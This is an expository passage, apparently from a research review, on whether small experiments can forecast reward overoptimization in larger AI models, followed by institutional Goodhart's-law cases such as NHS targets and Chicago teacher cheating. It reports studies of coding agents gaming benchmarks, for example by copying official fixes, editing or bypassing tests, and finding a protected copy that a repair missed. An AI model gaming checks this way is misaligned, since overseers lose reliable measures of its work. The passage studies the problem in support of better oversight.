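Developers usually have to judge the risk of a large training run from smaller, cheaper ones. Suppose a developer has trained a small coding model for 500 steps and seen no harmful overoptimization. They might want to predict the effect of more optimization pressure on the same model, such as training it for 5,000 steps. Or they might want to predict what happens in a model that is ten times as large, or one that has a new ability, such as finding and reading the script that grades its work.

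Small experiments can be used to predict the effects of more optimization pressure, a larger model, or a new ability, but evidence for one of these predictions does little to support the others. If only the pressure increases, the proxy and the available exploits stay the same, so a curve fitted to early data has a fair chance of continuing to hold. A larger model may find the same exploits sooner, but it may also be better at doing the task as intended. A new ability can make possible an exploit that earlier experiments didn't measure, so there is no data from which to extrapolate its effect.

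### More pressure on the same system

The best-of-n formula of Gao and colleagues correctly predicted gold scores at much larger n than in the data used to fit it. This is good evidence that a peak is predictable when only the pressure changes, although the increase in d was modest. Their formulas predicted the proxy score less well, underestimating it at high KL. A developer could therefore forecast the gold score fairly well and still underestimate the gap between it and the proxy score.

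Jones and colleagues extrapolated much further, from hundreds of test queries to tens of thousands. For each query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a given harmful behavior. This provides information even about queries that have never produced harm, because a chance of one in a thousand is more worrying than one in a million.

The forecast uses only the ten riskiest queries in the test. It converts each probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and assumes that the highest score grows linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries. Many common distributions have tails that behave this way. Under this assumption, every tenfold increase in queries multiplies −log p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

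If the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000, then −log p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, two thirds of its earlier value. The forecast continues as follows:

| Number of queries | −log p of the riskiest | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 13.8 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 9.2 | 1 in 10,000 |
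| 10,000 | 6.1 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 4.1 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 | 1 in 15 |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value, compared with 72 percent across all settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. The method is usually decent, but if the 72 percent and the average error cover the same forecasts, those outside the factor of ten missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average.

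The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a normal curve to all the scores. A forecast that is too low gives false reassurance. In a smaller test based on complete sampled answers, the forecasts were right 75 percent of the time about whether the highest probability would exceed one half.

The forecast assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries, and that the riskiest test queries belong to the same tail as the ones that will cause trouble later. A new strategy could break either assumption. Suppose one query in 50,000 reveals where the grading script is, and the model exploits it every time. A test of 900 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no such query, in which case its ten highest scores would reflect other kinds of risk. A set of 90,000 queries has an 83 percent chance of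 containing at least one. Jones and colleagues point out that attackers also change their queries in response to what works. Further training changes the elicitation probabilities, so the forecast applies to wider use of a finished model and not to its successor.

### Larger models

In the 2022 experiments, the fitted coefficients changed smoothly over a thousandfold range of reward model sizes, so the effect of size was predictable. But an experiment could still be too small to be useful. Gao and colleagues left out two reward models with fewer than 3 million parameters because those models barely beat chance and didn't fit the trend.

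There is much less evidence on policy size. Gao and colleagues tested only two policies, one five times as large as the other, and both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. They repeated the comparison with a reward model 250 times as large and got similar results. This surprised them, because they had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. They suggested that a larger policy may start from a better model of how people write, without putting more pressure on the reward model. But two sizes can't establish a trend, and Gao and colleagues advised caution about extrapolating.

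Raychev and colleagues later found that policy size had a large effect when the judge reasoned before giving its verdict. The gold rating peaked around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. For policies with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, it peaked near the end of the recorded training. A developer who had tested only the two smallest policies for that long would have seen almost no decline and had little reason to expect one so early in the largest.

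The choice of axis doesn't explain the disagreement with the 2022 result, because Gao and colleagues' larger policy would have peaked later, not earlier, than the smaller one if measured in training steps. The judges, policies and training methods all differed, and Raychev and colleagues don't claim to have found the mechanism.

Other studies found that larger models did better, as in the experiments by Rafailov and colleagues described earlier. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that exploitation decreased with model size, though even the best combination of model, reward and data had an exploitation rate of 11.9 percent at 32 billion parameters. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding agents' scores on visible and hidden tests. The gap was smaller for more capable models but never zero. Weak and strong models both scored close to the maximum on the visible tests,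 so only the hidden tests showed the difference between them.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) compares several of these conflicting results and notes that parameter count alone is an ambiguous measure of capability, since developers normally increase training data along with model size. Enlarging a policy network in a traffic simulator is quite different from enlarging a language model and training it on more text.

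A model's behavior before training is a poor guide to what training will do, whatever the model's size. Deng and colleagues argue that this behavior alone isn't enough to forecast when exploitation will begin, because a model that rarely exploits anything at first may discover a loophole during training and quickly come to rely on it. They instead base their forecasts on a few earlier runs in the same training environment.

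### Estimating a proxy's robustness before training

Examining the proxy itself would take less work. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons would be equally robust to optimization, even if one reached that error by being larger and the other by training on more data, but their results supported this only weakly.

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) proposed statistics for this purpose. Ye and Benton trained the open model Qwen3-8B to write short stories, and used the scores of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1, as the goal. The proxy was another copy of Qwen3-8B, which they prompted or fine-tuned to grade as Claude Opus 4.1 would.

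When a proxy learned only from the expert's numerical scores, the policy overoptimized it within 200 training steps, and did so again within 200 steps each time Ye and Benton updated the proxy with fresh scores. A proxy that learned from the expert's full written critiques withstood optimization much better.

Their main statistic is the correlation between the proxy's scores and the expert's across several answers to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. They reason that a small training step makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its proxy score is above the average for that prompt. If such answers also tend to score above average with the expert, the step should raise the expert's score.

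The correlation was more useful for comparing proxies of the same kind than proxies of different kinds. Among proxies that graded with a written rubric, those with a higher correlation usually led to better stories. But proxies prompted with examples of the expert's grading could have a high correlation and still fail sooner than those with rubrics.

Correlation with the expert on stories from the untrained policy also didn't reveal an important difference between fine-tuned proxies. It was similar for proxies from successive rounds of feedback. But when Ye and Benton restarted training from the beginning, the proxies from the second and third rounds recovered all of the performance achieved by training on the expert's own scores, while the one from the first round didn't. The correlations differed only after several hundred training steps.

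Ye and Benton also estimated at each step how much the latest update should change the expert's score. The great majority of these estimates predicted gains, even while the expert's score was falling. Around step 560 they predicted a decline, but a much smaller one than occurred. Ye and Benton suggest that faults such as incoherence, invented facts and excessive length can make the score collapse very suddenly.

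A rare exploit can also leave the correlation between the proxy and the goal almost unchanged. Suppose the two give identical scores to ordinary outputs, and those scores follow a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but one output in 10,000 scores 5 on the proxy and −5 on the goal. The correlation is still 0.995, yet best-of-10,000 sampling would select the exploit about 63 percent of the time.

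In a second task, Ye and Benton trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan alignment research experiments and saw "more dramatic and sudden over-optimization" than with Qwen3-8B. This is consistent with failures becoming more abrupt in more capable models, but the tasks also differed, and Ye and Benton did only one or two training runs per setup.

Measurements during training may give better warnings. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) computes a score by probing the model at each checkpoint. When the model exploited the reward in less than 5 percent of cases but had a high score, its exploitation rate 20 steps later averaged 37 percent. When the rate was already 15 to 30 percent but the score was low, the later rate averaged only 25 percent. The score therefore helped predict later exploitation in a way the current rate didn't, though 20 steps is short notice.

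### Exploit rates across model generations

Successive commercial models provide a rough test of whether exploitation grows with capability. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) examined how agents had passed tasks in five benchmarks. The largest changes were on SWE-bench Pro, where agents fix software and could sometimes copy the official fix from the project's version history. The table gives the share of passed tasks with evidence that the agent deliberately exploited the benchmark.

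| Model | Passed tasks compared | Exploited | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% | 15–38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% | 60–84% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% | 4–25% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 104 | 2% | 0.5–7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% | 59–76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% | 0–4% |

For both developers, the rate rose steeply and then fell. A straight line through each developer's first two results on the log-odds scale would have predicted 96 percent for Fable 5.1 and more than 99 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

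It isn't clear whether the rise was sudden or gradual. The comparison leaves out the OpenAI models released between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, and three data points per developer would be too few to tell anyway. The rise also looks less abrupt if one counts every pass the agent didn't earn, including those without clear evidence of intent. On that measure, the rate for OpenAI's models went from 30 percent to 70 percent and then to 4 percent.

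The fall could reflect better training, but Luo and colleagues don't attribute it to better alignment. They compared existing records in which access to the internet and version history varied, so a locked-down environment may account for some of the fall. Differences in which tasks the models passed explain little of it, since Fable 5's rate was 67 percent on the 36 tasks that both models passed.

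Other benchmarks give different results. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) changed the tests for programming tasks to contradict the instructions, so an agent could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of one set of realistic software tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7. *EvilGenie* (2025) likewise found a downward trend in cheating among Anthropic's reasoning models, and *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the exploitation that users had reported in earlier ones.

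The results also depend heavily on instructions. On one set of short programming problems, Zhong and colleagues reduced GPT-5's cheating from 92 to 1 percent by telling it to stop and report flawed tests. On the realistic software tasks, a similar instruction reduced cheating only from 66 to 54 percent, but letting the model hand the task back to a person reduced it to 9 percent.

How often a model cheats also depends on the benchmark. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) tested four newer models on two of the earlier benchmarks. Each model cheated on 78 to 100 percent of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2 percent in EvilGenie, so a developer who relied on EvilGenie alone would have thought that these models almost never cheat. The models' ranking changed too. On the paper's own benchmark, which leaves the solution in a folder that agents are told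 not to explore, GLM-5.2 cheated more than the other three, although it had cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

These comparisons show that exploitation can increase greatly within a few releases and can also fall again. A forecast based on capability alone would have missed the fall. The comparisons don't show that exploitation rises steadily with capability or that it appears at a fixed level.

### What a useful warning has to do

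Pan and colleagues concluded from their simulations that "trend extrapolation alone is not enough" to make machine learning safe. They recommended looking inside models for new behaviors before those behaviors dominate. Their results are evidence that larger networks can adopt new strategies, but weaker evidence that no measurement could have given a warning, because nobody has checked how sharp the transitions were.

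GPT-5.1 Codex exploited only two of 104 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a warning that was easy to underrate. The result showed that the benchmark had weaknesses, but not that GPT-5.6 Sol would exploit 71 tasks. Small experiments may be better for showing which exploits are possible than for predicting how often a more capable model will use them. If so, developers should fix a loophole after the first few exploits instead of waiting for the rate to rise.

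A repair also needs to be tested with new attempts. In one of Luo and colleagues' cases, a repair blocked the command that an agent had used to see protected material, but left a readable copy elsewhere. The problem seemed solved when the old exploit was repeated, but in new attempts one agent in seven found the copy.

A warning must also come early enough to act on. If a proxy can fail within 200 steps, the developer has to measure performance on the true goal often, and each measurement takes resources. With prompted proxies, Ye and Benton used most of their expert feedback to choose between proxies and watch for overoptimization.

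False alarms are another problem when failures are rare. Suppose 5 of every 100 training runs fail, and a warning sign appears in 90 percent of the runs that fail and 10 percent of those that don't. About 14 runs will show the warning sign, and about two thirds of those will be false alarms. Developers might then start to ignore the warnings. The warning sign also has to work on failures other than those used to design it, which the trusted-policy detectors mentioned earlier did not do reliably.

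The case for using small experiments to predict failures in more capable systems would be weaker if researchers published a forecast from several small models, then trained a much larger one many times and found that performance on the intended goal collapsed at an optimization pressure they had forecast to be safe. It would be weaker still if the log-odds of the exploit had shown no trend in any of the smaller models, despite enough samples to detect one.

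The case for unpredictable failure would be weaker if someone repeated the 2022 simulations with many networks of each size and found that the share of runs with the exploit grew gradually, starting well before the reported transitions. Using smaller models to accurately forecast failures in models a hundred times larger would weaken it even more, especially if the smaller models had never used the exploits involved.

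## Gradual and sudden collapse of performance measures in institutions

Goodhart's law began as an observation about how much money people in Britain hold. In 1970, Goodhart and Andrew Crockett, both then at the Bank of England, studied how these holdings depend on income, prices and interest rates. *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) recounts that the relationship at first looked quite stable. Another Bank economist concluded in 1972 that such equations were accurate enough to guide monetary policy.

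By then the Bank had changed the system that the equations described. In September 1971, a reform called Competition and Credit Control removed the ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up their agreement on interest rates. Three years later, Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* fitted equations to pre-reform data and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. If the equations had still been valid, about one forecast in twenty would have missed by more than two standard errors.

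The forecasts for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, missed by that much in eight of the ten quarters, beginning with the first. The forecasts for M1, a narrower measure, did so in only two. For the M3 held by individuals, the equation worked well for six quarters and then got steadily worse, until it missed by almost four standard errors in early 1974. So after a single reform, one relationship broke at once, another began to fail after a year and a half, and a third mostly held.

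*Competition and Credit Control* (Goodhart, 2014) explains why M3 grew so fast. Before the reform, the gap between the interest rates on loans and deposits had been constant, so nobody could estimate from past data what would happen if it changed. After the reform, banks competed for deposits and the gap narrowed. At times deposits paid more than loans cost, and companies could profit by borrowing money and depositing it. M3 rose without much effect on the rest of the economy. Goodhart had warned in February 1971 that M3 might mislead after the reform, and had recommended watching M1 instead.

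This is closer to a change of regime than to gaming. *The long road to 1981* points out that the government's credit limits for 1969 to 1971 were not targets for the money supply, and that companies borrowed in order to deposit the money and earn interest. Goodhart's conclusion in 1975 was broader. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) quotes it as saying that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed on it ...". The American psychologist Donald Campbell proposed a similar law in the same decade: the more people rely on a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it is supposed to monitor.

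### How bonuses draw effort away from unmeasured work

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models a worker who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores, which measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking.

Suppose the teacher puts effort x into basic skills and effort y into creative thinking, at a personal cost of

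½x² + ½y² + ½xy − 6x − 6y.

The last two terms mean that the teacher enjoys doing some of each task. The term ½xy means that working harder at one task makes the other more tiring. If the school pays a bonus of b for each unit of x, the teacher's best choice is x = 4 + 4b/3 and y = 4 − 2b/3, until y reaches zero. Suppose also that pupils need both kinds of teaching, so the value to them is xy.

| Bonus b | Measured effort x | Unmeasured effort y | Value to pupils |
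|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 3 | 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 4.5 | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| 6 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5 | 13.5 | 0 | 0 |

A small bonus helps because the teacher works harder overall. Above a bonus of 1.5, the loss of creative teaching outweighs the gain in basic skills. Test results improve throughout, while unmeasured effort falls linearly to zero at a bonus of 6.

The more easily the teacher can swap one task for the other, the smaller the bonus at which creative teaching stops. If we replace the ½ in ½xy with 0.9, and adjust the teacher's enjoyment so that effort still starts at 4 and 4, creative teaching stops at a bonus of 0.84. With 0.99 it stops at 0.08. With 1, the cost depends only on total effort. A teacher without a bonus is then willing to divide that effort however the school asks, but any bonus, however small, moves all of it to the measured task, and the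 value to pupils drops straight from 16 to 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom proved that in this last case the employer should pay a fixed wage if the measured work is worthless without the unmeasured work. They offer this as one reason bonuses are less common than simpler theories predict. But if doing one task makes the other easier, a bonus for the measured task increases effort on both.

### Why gaming can start suddenly

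The teacher in this model neglects some work but doesn't falsify anything. Falsification often has a threshold, because many institutions reward people for reaching a cutoff.

Suppose an ambulance service passes if it reaches 75 percent of emergencies within eight minutes. Passing benefits its manager by 5 units, and each percentage point of falsification harms the manager by 1 unit. A manager whose true figure is 72 percent gains by falsifying three points, but one whose true figure is 60 percent would lose by falsifying the 15 points needed. If the value of passing rises to 10, every manager with a true figure between 65 and 75 percent gains by falsifying. Each manager switches abruptly from accurate to false records, but if the true figures are evenly spread, the number of false records grows in proportion to the value of passing. If most services were at 68 or 69 percent, nearly all the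 managers would switch as that value rose from 6 to 7.

Cheating can also carry a risk, such as dismissal, that may be about the same for a small fraud as for a large one. Suppose a teacher counts this risk as a loss of 10 and can add up to 20 points to a class's score by changing answers. If the reward is 0.4 per point, cheating would bring at most 8, so the teacher stays honest. At 0.6 it would bring up to 12, so the teacher cheats by the full 20 points. A smaller fraud would carry the same risk for less reward, so there is no mild stage to serve as a warning.

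People also copy each other. Bevan and Hood describe a "Gresham's law" of gaming, in which honest managers learn that honesty puts them at a disadvantage and start to game too. A 1978 example from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, adapted here to managers, shows how sensitive this process can be. In a group of 100 managers, one games regardless of what the others do, a second will game if one colleague does, a third if two do, and so on, so all 100 end up gaming. If the second manager waits for two colleagues instead of one, only the first manager games. A survey of the managers' attitudes would find almost no difference between the two groups.

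People may suddenly discover a decline that has been gradual. If a measure loses a tenth of its remaining accuracy every year and nobody checks it for five years, the first check reveals a loss of 41 percent. Trust in the measure then collapses, although the measure is no worse than it was the day before.

### Waiting times and ambulances in England

From 2001, the English health service rated each hospital and ambulance organization (known as a trust) from zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets, and published the ratings. A few key targets counted most. Managers of trusts with poor ratings faced public shaming and a greater risk of losing their jobs. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so Bevan and Hood could compare England with those countries, and also compare England before and after the ratings began.

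Reported performance in England improved. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23 percent in 2002 to 5.3 percent by the spring of 2004. In March 2003, almost no one waiting for planned hospital admission in England had waited more than 12 months, compared with 10 percent of those waiting in Scotland, 16 percent in Wales and 22 percent in Northern Ireland.

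The ambulance figures show what happened when pressure was added to an existing measure. From 1996, ambulance services had a target of reaching 75 percent of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40 percent. After the target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, reported performance jumped, and the worst service reached nearly 70 percent.

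Some of this improvement was false. Inspectors found that a third of ambulance trusts had "corrected" their response times. The number of responses normally declines irregularly from one minute to the next, but the corrected records had a spike at eight minutes. This suggests that staff had recorded responses of eight to nine minutes as taking eight minutes or less. The share of emergency calls that trusts classed as life-threatening also ranged from less than 10 percent to more than 50 percent.

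Other trusts met their targets by letting unmeasured parts of their service get worse. Some hospitals made patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours, which kept those ambulances from answering other calls. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by canceling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 of its patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

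Even so, patients' reports suggest that part of the improvement was real. In 2002–03, 139 of 158 hospital trusts officially saw 90 percent of emergency patients within four hours, but only 69 percent of patients in a survey said they had been seen that quickly. Two years later, the official figure was 96 percent and the survey figure was 77 percent. The official figures were too high in both years, but the survey figure also rose by eight points.

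Bevan later defended the system in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (Bevan, 2009), where he answered no and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care. The London School of Economics' account of his research, *Improving public services*, notes that by 2002 hospital waits had fallen in England but risen in Wales, although funding and goals were broadly similar. It also reports his conclusion that strong incentives lead to both better reported performance and attempts to game the system.

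It is much harder to say whether gaming spread gradually or suddenly. Ambulance performance jumped when the pressure increased, but nobody measured how much gaming occurred each year. Bevan and Hood call the lack of systematic checks an "audit hole", and what people knew about gaming came mostly from scattered inquiries. One found that nine trusts had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. Three had been doing so for about three years or more, and five of the nine cases came to light only after pressure from outsiders, so at least in these cases, the gaming was discovered more suddenly than it developed.

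### Teachers who changed answers in Chicago

Jacob and Levitt (2002), in *Rotten Apples*, found a way to estimate unreported cheating by teachers. They had every answer that Chicago pupils in third to seventh grade gave on a standardized test between 1993 and 2000. If a teacher changes answers after the test, the class's scores should rise unexpectedly and fall back the next year. The answer sheets may also contain odd patterns, such as many pupils giving the same block of right answers, or pupils getting hard questions right and easy ones wrong.

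Either sign can occur by chance, so Jacob and Levitt counted how many classes showed both. Suppose that 5 percent of honest classes have suspicious score changes and 5 percent have suspicious answers, independently. About 25 of 10,000 classes should then have both. If 135 do, at least 110 teachers probably cheated. From the real data, Jacob and Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in 4 to 5 percent of classrooms a year. When they applied the method to imaginary classes of randomly chosen pupils, they found no cheating.

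Jacob and Levitt report in *Catching Cheating Teachers* that Chicago retested more than 100 classes under this method in 2002. Scores fell sharply in the classes they had flagged for likely cheating. Randomly chosen classes and classes with equally large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains.

The pressure came from a 1996 reform that put schools on probation if fewer than 15 percent of their pupils reached the national norm in reading, and required pupils in certain grades to reach a minimum score to move up. Across all classes, the increase in cheating after the reform was not statistically significant, but it was concentrated in the classes where these thresholds mattered. In classes one standard deviation below average, probation raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points, and the new promotion rule raised it by about 0.65, compared with an overall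 rate of 1.1 percent. Classes one standard deviation above average showed no significant change.

Teachers also cheated more when it was easier. They were about 50 percent more likely to cheat if they gave the test to their own pupils, and 65 percent less likely in classes that combined two grades, where they would have had to keep track of two sets of right answers.

These results fit the idea that a pass mark makes cheating worthwhile only for some people. They can't show how abruptly the change came, because Jacob and Levitt compared the years before and after the reform and didn't track the pressure as it increased. Their count also misses much of the cheating. When they simulated changing six answers for half the class, they caught little more than half of the clumsy cheating and about a third of the careful cheating. With three answers changed for a quarter of the class, they caught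 less than 4 percent of either. A teacher who began by changing a few answers and gradually changed more would therefore have seemed to start cheating suddenly.

The test still worked as a measure of the whole city. Jacob and Levitt calculated that even if every additional case of cheating had raised a class's reading scores by two grade levels, the citywide average would have risen by only about 0.01 of a grade level. In the cheating classrooms, though, the scores were a poor measure of what the pupils had learned.

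### Mortgage models that failed before anyone noticed

Before 2007, investors and rating agencies used statistical models to predict how many American homeowners would default on their mortgages. The models relied on facts that a lender can document, such as a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. A loan officer can learn other things from an interview, such as that the borrower may soon lose their job, but can't prove them to an investor.

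*The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) argues that lenders stopped gathering this second kind of information once they could sell their loans. Lenders sold about 30 percent of subprime loans (loans to borrowers with weak credit) through securitization in 1997 and almost 85 percent in 2006. Over the same period, the share of variation in interest rates explained by credit scores and loan-to-value ratios rose from 3 to almost 50 percent. Lenders were apparently basing their decisions increasingly on what investors could see.

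In a simplified version of Rajan and colleagues' argument, each lender has a threshold. Suppose that interviewing an applicant costs $300 and saves the lender an average of $1,000 in losses if it keeps the loan, but nothing if it sells the loan. Interviews are then worth their cost only if the lender expects to sell less than 70 percent of its loans, and above that share it stops interviewing altogether. Rajan and colleagues expect that lenders moved to heavy securitization at different times, which would make the change gradual across the market. They had no data on how much each lender securitized, so they couldn't check whether individual lenders switched abruptly.

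A model fitted to loans from 1997 to 2000 underestimated how many loans from 2001 to 2006 would default within two years, and the error grew as securitization increased. The error was largest where an interview would have been most useful, among borrowers with low credit scores, small down payments or little documentation. As a check, a similar model was fitted to the earliest low-documentation loans and tested on those from 1999 and 2000, before securitization became so common, and its average error was about zero.

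The decay was therefore gradual, even though it was discovered suddenly. An index based on the cost of insuring top-rated subprime securities fell by about 45 percent in the eight months from July 2007. That November, the rating agency Standard & Poor's raised its predicted defaults on loans without documentation by about 60 percent. But the two-year results for loans made in 2001 were complete by the end of 2003. Rajan and colleagues found that their model already underpredicted defaults on those loans, while house prices were still rising. Someone who had compared predictions with results every year could have seen the problem well before the crash.

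Falling house prices also caused defaults, especially on the later loans. When Rajan and colleagues accounted for house prices and kept refitting the model to more recent loans, about half the error remained. Their data included only loans that lenders had sold, so the study can't show directly how the same lenders treated the loans they kept.

### Publication and citation counts

Universities often decide whom to hire and promote by counting researchers' papers and citations. These counts can inflate for a long time without any visible failure. If every researcher splits each paper into two, every paper count doubles but the ranking stays the same, so a committee can still compare candidates as well as before. If only half of them do it, someone with six results and twelve papers outranks someone with ten results and ten papers.

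The ranking is therefore least reliable while the practice is spreading, and it can recover once everyone has adopted it. A fixed requirement, such as ten papers for promotion, keeps getting easier to meet as the practice spreads. A rising total could also mean that researchers are discovering more, so someone has to read the papers to determine the cause.

### Checking measures that people know about

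A measure can also work on past data and fail as soon as people know about it. Harold Shipman, an English family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. An inquiry later found that statistical monitoring of deaths would have identified him in 1988. Bevan and Hood doubt that it would have worked at the time. Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion, so if he had known the threshold, he would probably have stayed below it. The monitoring would also have cast suspicion on innocent doctors.

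Bevan and Hood therefore recommend keeping some details of the monitoring unpredictable, auditing the data that organizations report about themselves, and sending inspectors. In England, inspectors found much of the gaming, and staff often tell them things that don't appear in any statistic. An alternative is to change the target, as the English ambulance service later did, according to Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service*. The new target for the most serious calls was seven minutes, and the clock stopped only when the right kind of vehicle arrived.

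Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, compare institutions like these with trained models. They argue that the risk is greater with models because models are trained to optimize a measure and do so very efficiently. Their evidence is a set of case studies of both, including the bank Wells Fargo, whose employees opened 3.5 million accounts without customers' consent under pressure to sell each customer more products. The cases illustrate the problem in both settings but don't establish that models make measures fail faster or more abruptly than people do.

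Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several measures at once, since it is harder to game all of them. They cite a law firm that replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including quality of work and mentoring. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this helps to the extent that the new criteria capture work that nobody measured before. The lawyers still have a reason to neglect any work the firm can't measure.
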